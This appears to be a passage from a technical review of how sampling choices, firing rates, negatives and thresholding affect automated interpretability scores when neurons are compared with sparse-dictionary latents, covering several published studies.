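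This doesn't mean the frequent unit is better understood. A randomly chosen passage would activate it 30 per cent of the time, so its description raises the chance of activation about threefold, while the rare unit's description raises it fortyfold. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the firing rate when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, so it is a reasonable way to compare neurons with latents. Precision is the better measure of how likely a passage that fits the description is to activate the unit. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately would let readers calculate both measures.

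### Random negatives and hard negatives

Random negatives also make some descriptions look more exact than they are. The hypothetical unit from earlier sections fires on "fell" when a quantity goes down but not when someone falls asleep. Suppose it fires in 0.3 per cent of windows, and "fell" appears in another sense in a further 0.2 per cent. The description "the verb 'fell'" is too broad, with a precision of 60 per cent. But on average only 0.2 of 100 random negatives contain the verb, so in 82 per cent of tests none do and the description gets a perfect score. If all 100 negatives contained "fell" in another sense, its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

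EleutherAI argues that simulation, detection and fuzzing all mostly reward recall, and that random counterexamples reveal little about precision. The problem is worse for larger dictionaries because their latents are rarer and more specific. Explainers are also known to write overly broad descriptions, which Bills and colleagues noticed in their original work. EleutherAI's remedy is to take counterexamples from passages that activate similar latents but not the one being tested. For a latent that represents falling prices, the counterexamples would then be about rising prices or falling temperatures instead of recipes.

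Scores on hard negatives show whether a description distinguishes true matches from near misses, but they overstate how often it would fail in ordinary text, where near misses are uncommon. Researchers who know how common near misses are can combine scores on hard and random negatives into a single estimate, using the weights described above.

Hard negatives could also bias a comparison with neurons. A very large dictionary may contain several latents for slightly different kinds of price fall, so the nearest neighbour of each would be extremely close. Neurons, which are fewer and often mix several concepts, may have no neighbour like that. The test would then be harder for latents than for neurons, and would get harder as the dictionary grew, even if each latent remained equally clear. It would be fairer to choose negatives for both in the same way, for instance by searching the corpus for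 non-activating passages that resemble each unit's description.

Negatives can also differ from activating windows in ways unrelated to their text. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small. The pipeline had centred the activating windows on their strongest activation, which therefore fell on the middle token in 91 per cent of them. A rule that accepts a window whenever its middle token is marked, without using the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

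Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the negatives were placed at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. Language models may not use these clues, since they rarely followed the middle-token clue in the few stored items where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each scorer). A stronger safeguard is to score a shuffled description, one from another unit, on the same windows. Chen found that, on passages of ordinary web text cut at random positions, an open model with 8 billion parameters had an average simulation score of 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Computing separate shuffled baselines for neurons and latents would reveal any advantage that came from how the test windows were built.

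### Scoring latents without descriptions

Paulo and Belrose test whether an evaluator can tell a unit's activating passages from other text after seeing a few examples, without using descriptions. In their intruder test, the evaluator reads five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent being tested, with strengths from the same decile, and the fifth, the intruder, does not. The intruder activates a different latent in the dictionary and has random tokens highlighted so that it looks like the others. The score is how often the evaluator finds the intruder, averaged over deciles, and guessing would give 20 per cent.

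The researchers tested latents from four dictionaries trained on MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They served as the human judges and found the intruder 65 per cent of the time across 56 latents. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores put the latents in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85) but were usually lower. The researchers saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most latents, so the human scores for individual latents are rough.

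Accuracy again varied with activation strength. Human accuracy was 78 per cent on the highest deciles, and accuracy could be up to 20 points lower on the weakest activations than on the strongest. It stayed well above chance throughout, and the clearest latents scored above 75 per cent even in the lowest deciles. The weaker activations are therefore not just noise, but testing only the strongest ones would overstate how clear the average latent is.

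In a variant, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If each latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, the odd one out should be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 per cent of the time when four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom. When four came from the bottom decile and one from the top, it succeeded only 13 per cent of the time, which is below chance, perhaps because the strongest example looked like the most typical one. So even for latents, the passages with the strongest activations differ recognisably from those with the weakest.

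Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether activating passages resemble one another more than they resemble other text. Scores were close to chance (0.5) except in the top decile, where they were between 0.64 and 0.70. Their correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose think the embedding model gives too little weight to the highlighted token, which often distinguishes one latent from another.

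They didn't test neurons. The intruder test would keep the explainer's mistakes out of a comparison, but researchers would still have to choose deciles and intruders. A neuron that fires on half of all tokens would also leave hardly any passages to serve as intruders.

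## How firing rate changes what a sampling rule selects

The share of a unit's activity that a sampling rule covers depends on how often the unit fires. In 10 million tokens, a latent with a firing rate of 0.0001 fires 1,000 times, while a neuron with a rate of 0.1 fires a million times.

### One rule, two kinds of evidence

The table shows which part of each unit's activity four sampling rules would cover.

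| Rule | Latent (1,000 firings) | Neuron (1,000,000 firings) |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest firings | top 2% | top 0.002% |
| 20 drawn from the strongest 1,000 | whole range | top 0.1% |
| 20 drawn from the strongest 1% | only 10 available | top 1% |
| Two drawn from each tenth of the ranking | whole range | whole range |

The second rule samples from a pool of fixed size, as MaxAct\* does. This amounts to random sampling for the latent but is close to top sampling for the neuron, so a comparison would pit a description of all the latent's activations against one of only the neuron's strongest activations. Defining the pool as a percentage removes this mismatch, but a latent that rarely fires may then have too few firings to fill the sample.

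The fourth rule covers the whole range of both units, but the weakest tenth of firings may be very different in each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) plots the activations of one neuron in Gemma 3 4B. Most lie close to zero, with long tails on both sides. Suppose the neuron's positive activations follow an exponential distribution, a simple curve of this shape, with mean $m$. The weakest tenth of a million firings then lies below $0.11m$, while the strongest firing is typically around $14m$, so two of the 20 examples would come from activity below 1 per cent of the neuron's maximum.

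Many dictionaries can't produce activations that weak. Some keep only the $k$ largest latent activations at each token, and others, called JumpReLU dictionaries, set every activation below a learned threshold to zero. A latent's lowest tenth therefore starts at a cut-off that comes from training, whereas a neuron's starts at zero.

### How many windows contain a firing

If a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that all $L$ tokens of a window are silent is $(1-p)^L$. The chance that the window contains at least one firing is therefore

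$$P = 1-(1-p)^L.$$

| Firing rate | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.32% | 0.64% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 97% | 99.9% |

Ten million tokens make 312,500 windows of 32 tokens. The latent never fires in about 311,500 of them, while the neuron never fires in only about 10,700. That is still enough for a test that needs 100 non-activating windows, but a neuron that fires on more than about 22 per cent of tokens would have too few. With 64-token windows, the limit drops to about 11 per cent.

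The silent windows of a dense neuron are also unusual text. If a neuron fires on commas, its silent windows are headings, columns of numbers and other passages without commas. These windows make up 3 per cent of the corpus but half of a balanced test. The latent's silent windows, by contrast, are almost a random sample of the corpus.

Firing rate also affects what quantile sampling selects when researchers rank windows by their highest activation. An activating window of the latent nearly always contains one firing. An activating window of the neuron contains 3.3 on average, and the strongest one determines the window's rank. The chance that a window contains no firing above the weakest fraction $u$ of the unit's firings is $(1-p(1-u))^L$. Solving for $u$ shows where the peaks of the ranked windows lie:

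| Activating windows, ranked by peak | Latent's peaks | Neuron's peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest tenth | weakest 10% of firings | weakest 38% |
| Weaker half | weakest 50% | weakest 80% |
| Strongest tenth | strongest 10% | strongest 3% |

In half of the neuron's windows, the strongest activation is therefore in the top fifth of its firings. Its near-zero activations seldom determine a window's rank, but they still appear as marked tokens beside a stronger one. Forty random activating windows would contain about 130 marked tokens for the neuron and 40 for the latent, so the explainer would have to find a pattern in about three times as many marks, many of them weak.

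### When firings come in runs

Real firings are not independent. The GPT-2 neuron for Commonwealth English, for instance, should stay active through much of a British article and be quiet in an American one. Suppose firings come in runs with an average length of $r$ tokens, and that after any silent token a new run starts with probability $q = p/(r(1-p))$, which keeps the overall rate at $p$. The chance that a window contains a firing becomes

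$$P = 1-(1-p)(1-q)^{L-1}.$$

For 32-token windows, this gives:

| Firing pattern | Latent, rate 0.0001 | Neuron, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 0.32% | 97% |
| Runs of 5 tokens | 0.07% | 55% |
| Runs of 10 tokens | 0.04% | 36% |
| Whole documents | 0.01% | 10% |

Clustering solves the shortage of silent windows for dense neurons. With runs of ten tokens, nearly two thirds of windows are silent. But those windows will often differ from the activating ones in subject or style, which may make the test easier.

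When a latent's firings are clustered, they fall in fewer windows. A latent that fires 1,000 times in runs of ten activates in about 128 of the 312,500 windows, fewer than the 140 that Paulo and colleagues' standard test uses. Two latents with the same firing rate can therefore differ in whether they receive a score.

### Whether a yes-or-no test suits both

Paulo and colleagues justify yes-or-no scoring by the sparsity of latents. They argue that one could capture most of a latent's variance by predicting its mean non-zero activation wherever it fires and zero elsewhere. If the non-zero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of variance that such a prediction captures is

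$$\frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{s^2+(1-p)\,m^2}.$$

With exponential activations, where $s=m$, the share is 50 per cent for the latent and 47 per cent for the neuron. The difference in sparsity between these two units therefore has little effect on the share by itself. How widely the non-zero activations vary matters more. A yes-or-no test suits a unit whose firings all have similar strength, and a cut-off that removes weak firings usually makes the remaining ones more similar.

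### Three ways to make neurons sparser

Researchers can reduce a neuron's firing rate before sampling, but each method defines a new unit, and the resulting score belongs to that unit.

The simplest method is a magnitude threshold, which sets every activation weaker than some value $\tau$ to zero. One threshold may not work for a whole model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the threshold needed to keep a fixed number of neurons grows about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3 models. A separate threshold for each neuron could give every neuron the same firing rate. To lower the example neuron's rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, the threshold would have to remove 99.9 per cent of its firings.

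Top-k thresholding keeps the $k$ most active neurons at each token and sets the rest to zero. The cut-off adjusts to each layer and token, but whether a neuron counts as active depends on the other neurons. An activation of 3 may be kept at one token and set to zero at the next because more neurons are strongly active there. Firing rates still differ between neurons, because the method fixes only their average, at $k/n$ for a layer of $n$ neurons.

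The next table applies this to a layer of 10,240 neurons, as in Gemma 3 4B, assuming each neuron originally fires on 10 per cent of tokens. The last column again assumes independent tokens.

| $k$ | Average firing rate | Share of original firings kept | 32-token windows with a firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 64 | 0.6% | 6% | 18% |
| 256 | 2.5% | 25% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 10% | 100% | 97% |

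Ye and colleagues used $k=10$ in their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues tried 32 and 256, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend about 64. These choices produce very different units. With $k=64$, a quantile sample labelled "whole range" covers only the strongest 6 per cent of the average neuron's firings, so even its lowest decile starts around the 94th percentile of the original activity.

Top-k thresholding does not give neurons the same firing rate as latents either. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder with 262,000 latents, 47 are active at a typical token, so each latent fires on an average of 0.018 per cent of tokens. Keeping 47 of 10,240 neurons gives an average rate of 0.46 per cent, about 26 times as high. Matching the transcoder's rate would require keeping only about two neurons per token. Researchers must therefore choose between matching the number of active units per token, which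 gives two codes of equal length for each token, and matching the firing rate per unit, which makes a sampling rule select similar shares of each unit's activity.

The third method applies to gated neurons, with activation $a=\sigma(g)\,u$. Here $g=\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and $u=\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{x}$ are two readings of the input, and $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative $g$ and close to $g$ for large positive $g$. A strong activation usually needs a large positive $g$, but $u$ can have either sign. The input direction that increases $a$ fastest is approximately

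$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,a \approx u\,\mathbf{w}_g+g\,\mathbf{w}_u.$$

When $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this points along $\mathbf{w}_u+\mathbf{w}_g$ for positive activations and along $\mathbf{w}_u-\mathbf{w}_g$ for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that $\mathbf{w}_u$ and $\mathbf{w}_g$ are nearly perpendicular in the models they surveyed, which makes the two input directions nearly unrelated when $\mathbf{w}_u$ and $\mathbf{w}_g$ are also similar in length. They therefore split each neuron into two units, $\max(a,0)$ and $\max(-a,0)$.

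Without this split, ranking activations from highest to lowest puts strong negative responses in the bottom decile instead of weak ones, and ranking by absolute value mixes two input patterns in the top windows. Ye and colleagues select neurons by absolute value but count only positive activations as firings. If strong activations are positive and negative equally often, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found, about half of the ten neurons retained at each token would not count as active.

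Sign splitting keeps all of a neuron's activity, because subtracting one half from the other restores the original activation. But a neuron with one clear meaning for each sign then counts as two clear units instead of one ambiguous one. That seems reasonable when comparing neurons with latents, which are never negative. In a large transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the typical neuron with any matching latents had two, usually one for each sign.

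As a baseline for their test of altering latents, Paulo and colleagues built a dictionary from 131,072 random directions. They kept only the 50 most active at each token because, they explain, their sampling procedure needs sparsity to work properly. The procedure cuts each passage at the first firing. Without the limit of 50, a random direction might be positive at half of all tokens, which would leave passages of about two tokens. Their remark was about this baseline, but the same procedure would leave passages averaging ten tokens for a neuron that fires independently on a tenth of tokens.

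### Averages over units that fire at different rates

Dictionaries also contain dense units. A common training method penalises the number of latents active at each token, but Smith and colleagues point out that this controls only the average firing rate. The same average can come from latents that all fire rarely, or from a few that fire constantly and many that hardly ever fire. The usual summary score is a plain average over latents, so a constantly active latent gets the same weight as one that fires once in a million tokens.

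They illustrate the problem with an extreme dictionary. Most of its latents each detect one specific pair of words, and the remaining few reproduce the whole activation vector without making it any clearer. Suppose there are 127,500 word-pair latents, each firing once in 100,000 tokens and scoring 0.9, and 3,500 dense latents, each firing on half of all tokens and scoring 0.1. The plain average $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_j$, where $s_j$ is the score of latent $j$ and $m$ the number of latents, is 0.88. Weighting each score by the firing rate $p_j$ gives

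$$\frac{\sum_j p_j s_j}{\sum_j p_j} = 0.10.$$

The weighted average is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing. It estimates how well someone who picks an ordinary token will understand the latents active on it. Smith and colleagues consider this the better goal, and they recommend reporting both averages.

Frequency weighting changed the conclusions drawn from several kinds of real dictionary, each with 131,000 latents and trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Plain averages showed no clear pattern, but with frequency weighting, scores for nearly all the dictionaries fell as more latents were active per token. In the JumpReLU dictionaries examined more closely, latents that fired more often also had lower scores.

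Sampling could explain part of that decline, because an explainer is given the same crowded and weak examples for a dense latent as for a dense neuron. The explainer in this study received top examples, examples from each quantile and some non-activating text. The results don't distinguish latents that have no clear meaning from latents whose meaning is hard to find in such a sample.

Smith and colleagues also changed the training penalty so that it rises with the square of a latent's firing rate. This largely removed latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens, and weighted scores tended to improve. But they worry that training may have split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to understand. They add that some dense latents may represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet.

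Frequency weighting would be harder to apply to neurons. A neuron that fires on half of all tokens would count 5,000 times as much as one that fires on one token in 10,000, even if most of its activations were close to zero, because the weight is the same for an activation of 0.01 as for one of 10. Top-k thresholding removes most of the weak firings, but then $k$ determines the weights as well as which windows are selected.

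### Whether thresholding makes the comparison fair

The best reason to threshold neurons is that training has already done something similar to latents. An explanation of an unthresholded neuron has to cover even its weakest activations, while a latent outputs zero in that range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many transcoder latents whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical such latent fired about a third as often as its neuron, even after the neurons were top-k thresholded with $k=32$. Part of a latent's advantage over its neuron may therefore come from responding to a narrower set of passages.

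Thresholding also makes the two kinds of unit harder for an evaluator to tell apart. Ye and colleagues showed an annotator 50 units from each of four sources, with ten strongly activating texts per unit, and asked where each unit came from. The annotator identified 86 per cent of the untreated neurons, mainly by their small and variable activation values, but only 28 per cent of the thresholded ones, close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. An evaluator who can recognise neurons by their activation values may judge them differently for reasons unrelated to meaning.

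The main objection to thresholding is that it removes much of what neurons do. With ten neurons per token, Ye and colleagues reproduced only 16 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse autoencoders for the same layers reproduced 70 per cent in Gemma and 59 per cent in Llama.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reply, in effect, that variance is the wrong measure. They replaced MLP outputs with the contribution of the top-k neurons, passed through a trained linear map, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed less than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was larger. This is good evidence that the strongest activations carry much of the information behind the model's predictions, but weaker evidence that the remaining activations do nothing, because the trained map can compensate for some of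 what they contributed. Without the map, reconstructing the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B from the top-k neurons was less accurate than always predicting the mean output.

Neurons also seem to compare worst with latents on the activations that thresholding removes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons matched transcoder latents when a language-model judge was given only the most strongly activating passages, but fell behind when the passages came from the whole retained range. A larger $k$ extends that range to weaker activations, so a study could make neurons look more interpretable just by choosing a smaller $k$.

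Thresholding does not remove every sign of multiple meanings. One neuron in Gemma 3 4B responds to "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", all among its 4,096 strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also took the 4,096 strongest positive activations of each of 50 random neurons in one million tokens. This keeps 0.4 per cent of tokens, close to the average rate that $k=64$ leaves. They then sorted each neuron's passages into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active. Given examples from two groups, a language model assigned a new passage to the correct one 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The groups needn't be unrelated meanings, since the hypothetical unit for "fell" would also produce separate groups for share prices and river levels. Running the same test on latents would show how much of this variety is specific to neurons.

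Thresholding is therefore fair for comparing two sparse descriptions of a layer, but a good score for thresholded neurons doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning across its full range of activations. Testing that would require sampling the discarded activations too and scoring them separately, ideally at several values of $k$. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations, but suspect from informal checks that weak ones may be at least as interpretable. If they are right, neurons score worse outside their strongest activations because they respond to different things at different strengths, rather than because their weak activations are noise.

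## Sampling in the first neuron-versus-dictionary comparisons

Three early studies did much to establish the view that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published theirs within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied Bricken and colleagues' method to a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. None of the three used top-k thresholding, so each applied the same sampling rule to very sparse and dense units.

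| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | one-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Latents come from | residual stream (MLP in an appendix) | MLP activations | residual stream, middle layer |
| Compared with | residual coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA (MLP neurons in an appendix) | the 512 neurons of the same layer | random MLP neurons |
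| Explanation text | OpenWebText | the Pile | the dictionary's training text |
| Window | 64 tokens | 9 tokens | same pipeline as Bricken and colleagues |
| Explainer's windows | 5 top | 10 top, 24 from lower activation levels, 5 random, 10 with the unit's top tokens in other contexts | same pipeline |
| Scorer's windows | 5 top, 5 random | 6 top, 24 from lower levels, 10 random, 20 with top tokens in other contexts | same pipeline |
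| Explainer and scorer | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 for both | Claude 3 Opus for both |
| Score | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation | same pipeline |
| Units | 150 per method | 162 in the human test | 100 latents, 100 neurons |
| Result | latents far ahead in early layers, barely ahead in the last | latents well ahead | latents ahead |

### Learned directions in a residual stream

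Cunningham and colleagues took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their main comparison was between latents of the residual stream and the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. The latents' lead shrank with depth. They were about as interpretable as the ICA directions in layer 4 and little more interpretable than the alternatives in the final layer. The comparison did not include MLP neurons. The stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, so the latents' lead over them is weak evidence about MLP neurons, since an activation function acts on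 each of those neurons separately.

The mixture of top and random fragments probably favours the sparser unit. Bricken and colleagues point out that if a unit is silent in most random text, the test mainly checks whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. The test was harder for the coordinates and random directions. Cunningham and colleagues set the negative activations of these units to zero, which would leave them active on roughly half of all tokens, so the scorer had to predict many moderate values in their random fragments. Latents with a longer upper tail of activations also tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues treat a long tail as the mark of a real concept because interference from other concepts should look like bell-shaped noise, but a test built from extreme activations would produce the same correlation.

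To address this concern, the paper repeats the test using only random fragments. All scores drop, but the latents still score higher than every baseline, most clearly in the early layers. According to the paper, even this version probably understates how interpretable the latents are, because they fire so rarely.

That is a good reply, but "random" means something different for each kind of unit. The protocol accepts a random fragment only if the unit's activation varies within it. A coordinate that is active half the time varies in practically every fragment, so nearly any window can enter its sample, whereas a latent varies only where it fires, so its sample contains only windows that activate it. If the random-only test kept this condition, it excluded text in which the latent never fires, which is where an overly broad description produces false positives, and the handicap is smaller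 than the paper suggests.

The explainer's sample also favours the latents, because five top fragments cover a larger share of the activity of a unit that rarely fires. In one of the paper's examples, a coordinate of the residual stream responds largely to apostrophes at its highest activations, but apostrophes explain very little of its middle and lower range. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes and whose weaker activations fall on similar things, such as other punctuation. An explainer shown only the five top fragments for each unit might describe both the same way, and only a test on weaker activations would distinguish them.

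A latent's encoder can also filter out weak activations along its direction, which the baselines could not do because they were cut off at zero. Cunningham and colleagues report a separate check that ruled this out as the reason the latents scored higher.

The paper reports mixed results from its comparison with real MLP neurons, which is in an appendix. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. The protocol skips any unit whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to be included. The MLP averages therefore compare only the latents that passed this filter with what must be nearly all of the neurons.

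### One layer and its own dictionary

Bricken and colleagues made a more like-for-like comparison, between latents and the neurons whose activations those latents decompose. They trained the model and the dictionary on the Pile and also drew the explanation windows from it, so there was no mismatch between corpora. They excluded 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million, together 11 per cent of the dictionary's 4,096 latents.

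Their earlier work had relied mostly on top examples, and they write that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one when seen that way. To correct this, they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into intervals of equal width and drew windows from every interval. They also added hard negatives, which are windows where the unit's top tokens appear in other contexts. For a latent that fires on "the" in machine-learning text, these would contain "the" in text about other subjects.

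Unlike quantiles, intervals of equal width can hold different shares of the firings. For example, if activations follow an exponential distribution, the intervals above half the maximum hold the strongest 3 per cent of firings for a latent that fires 1,000 times, but the strongest 0.1 per cent for a neuron that fires a million times. About half of the interval windows come from above half the maximum, so they show a more extreme part of the neuron's distribution than of the latent's. If the strongest activations are the easiest to interpret, this should make the neuron look more interpretable. Claude 2 nevertheless predicted the latents' activations significantly better than the neurons'.

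However, the layout of the windows could have helped the latents. Each window appears to consist of a selected token with four tokens on either side. If a latent fired only on the selected tokens of the 30 test windows drawn from its range, a scorer could ignore the description, mark the middle token of all 60 windows as active, and still reach a correlation of 0.69, with activity counted as on or off. The same rule would reach only 0.17 for a neuron that also fired on 46 per cent of the other tokens, which is roughly the average in this study.

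One of the paper's controls suggests that this clue did not produce the result. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on the activations of a version of the model with shuffled weights. Some of its latents fire on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The rest fire on arbitrary-looking pieces of text, and their scores were distributed much like those of the neurons. These latents are presumably sparse too, and they were scored using the same kind of windows, so they should have scored high if sparsity and a centred token were enough.

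The same control also shows that a dictionary can raise its automated score by containing many narrow, trivial latents. Single-token latents get high scores so easily that the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Such latents do not account for the whole lead over neurons, because among latents that respond to more than one token, the trained dictionary again scored higher than the shuffled one.

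The latents did much worse on a reweighted version of the test. To make the sample represent ordinary text, Bricken and colleagues gave each random window a weight of 1 and each interval window a weight equal to the unit's firing rate multiplied by the share of its firings in that interval. The 24 windows from lower intervals then have a combined weight of at most 0.0002 for a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, compared with up to 0.92 for a neuron that fires on 46 per cent of tokens. The latent's score therefore depends almost entirely on the ten random windows, which total 90 tokens, and it has less than a 1 per cent chance of firing at all in them.

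After this correction, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The paper reports that 88 per cent of the latents' activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 54 per cent of the neurons'. The remaining 12 per cent is far too high for latents with typical firing rates between one in a thousand and one in a million, so the count may include the windows with top tokens in other contexts. Near-zero scores on so little text are poor evidence that the latents are unclear.

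According to the paper, the weighted test also gives higher scores to descriptions that include what a latent does not fire on. Even a small rate of false alarms lowers the score.

The human test is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it covers the activation range without depending on a simulated score. One of the researchers rated 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which units were neurons. The rubric has a maximum of 14 points and covers confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fits both the activating text and the output tokens that the unit promotes. The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the annotator could not form any hypothesis.

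Interpretations fitted stronger activation intervals better than weaker ones, even for latents. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one latent fires. That share is 25 per cent where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation is above 5.

The annotator may have been able to guess which units were neurons, as the annotator in Ye and colleagues' study usually could when they weren't thresholded. But a lead of 12 points out of 14 is too large for a slight bias to explain. It is less certain how far the result generalizes, because a layer with only 512 neurons has to handle the whole of the Pile, and each neuron may have more meanings than one in a large model.

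Bricken and colleagues also ran a test that used no text windows for scoring. They gave Claude a unit's description and 100 possible next tokens, half chosen at random and half from those the unit promotes most, and Claude judged which ones fitted the description. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The choice of windows still affects this result, because the explainer wrote the descriptions from them. The explainer had also seen each unit's ten most promoted tokens, which helped with both latents and neurons.

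### Latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

To test whether this held in a model that people used, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active at a typical token, so the average latent in even the smallest dictionary fired on less than 0.03 per cent of tokens. Across 10 million tokens, 2 per cent of latents in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 65 per cent in the largest. The comparison with neurons appears to use the smallest dictionary, so latents that never fire should have little effect on it.

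In the automated test, 100 random latents scored significantly higher on average than 100 random neurons. The test used the pipeline Bricken and colleagues built, so it has the same strengths, including windows from the whole activation range, and the same centred tokens. The paper doesn't describe a second run with shuffled weights.

The two groups also come from different parts of the network. The latents describe the residual stream, which collects the output of every earlier layer, while the neurons belong to single MLP blocks, so a difference in score could partly reflect where they come from. Templeton and colleagues chose this pairing to check whether the latents were simply copies of neurons in earlier layers, which would make a dictionary unnecessary. They found that 82 per cent of the latents they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any earlier neuron. This is good evidence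 that most of those latents are not copies, but it does not show that latents are more interpretable than the neurons of the layer the dictionary decomposes.

For a second measure, Claude 3 Opus rated how well a description matched the text on which a unit fired, from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). Randomly chosen latents again scored significantly higher than neurons, this time neurons from the preceding layer. The rubric covers only activating text, so it does not measure how often a unit fails to fire when the described concept is present. The researchers say they found this harder to measure. They checked it only by showing that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

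The rubric suits units that fire rarely. A neuron active on a large share of tokens will have many weak activations in unremarkable text, and no specific description will fit most of them. Latents also became less specific at weak activations, but Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned, because they expect very weak activations to mean little and the strongest to affect the model most. They also say that rounding small activations down to zero can make latents more specific with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. The study did not try this on neurons, which it might help at least as much.

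*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Anthropic paper names latents after their top examples and shows the rest of the range in evenly spaced intervals instead of deciles. It proposes labelling each interval with the share of activations it contains, such as 0.4 per cent. The request is fair because readers will naturally assume that equally sized panels represent similar amounts of the latent's activity, when the lowest panel may contain most of it.

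### Which scores can be set side by side

All three studies found a difference in the same direction, but their scores cannot be compared directly. Half of Cunningham and colleagues' test fragments contain a unit's strongest activations, compared with a tenth of Bricken and colleagues' windows. The two groups also use different correlation coefficients. Pearson's gives large activations extra influence, while Spearman's uses only their order.

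Using the same pipeline doesn't make scores comparable across studies either. Between 2023 and 2024, the explainer and scorer changed from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, and the model under study changed from a one-layer model to Sonnet, a commercial model. A higher score for Sonnet's neurons than for the one-layer model's neurons could come from either change. The 14-point human rubric also can't be converted into the 3-point specificity rubric, because only the human rubric considers the tokens a unit promotes.

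Comparisons within a study are more reliable, since both sides use the same explainer, scorer and text. The comparison between latents and neurons in the one-layer model is the most secure, because both come from the same site and the human ratings support the automated ones. The Sonnet comparison supports the same conclusion for a much larger model, but its latents and neurons come from different sites, which remains an open problem. In Pythia's residual stream, learned directions scored higher than other directions. In its MLP layers, many of the latents that fired often enough to be scored did better than neurons.

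*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without written explanations. Using five datasets and two language models, it measures how distinct a unit's activation distributions are for different labelled concepts, and finds that autoencoders separate concepts better than the models' own activations do. This method removes the effect of the passages shown to an explainer, although the choice of concepts and datasets can still influence the result.

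### Catalogues built separately

Public catalogues of descriptions make it easy to draw conclusions about neurons and dictionary latents from comparisons that nobody designed. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average simulation score of 0.61 for these descriptions, against 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. Neuronpedia offers explanations of latents from many dictionaries.

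Even scores of the same kind vary widely between projects. All three rows below give average correlations between true and simulated activations on a mixture of top-activating and random text.

| Units | Average score | Top and random excerpts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons in layer 10 (Bills and colleagues) | 0.147 | mixture of both |
| The first five latents in layer 1 of Pythia-70M (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.31 | 5 and 5 |
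| Llama 3.1 8B neurons (Choi and colleagues) | 0.61 | 20 and 5 |

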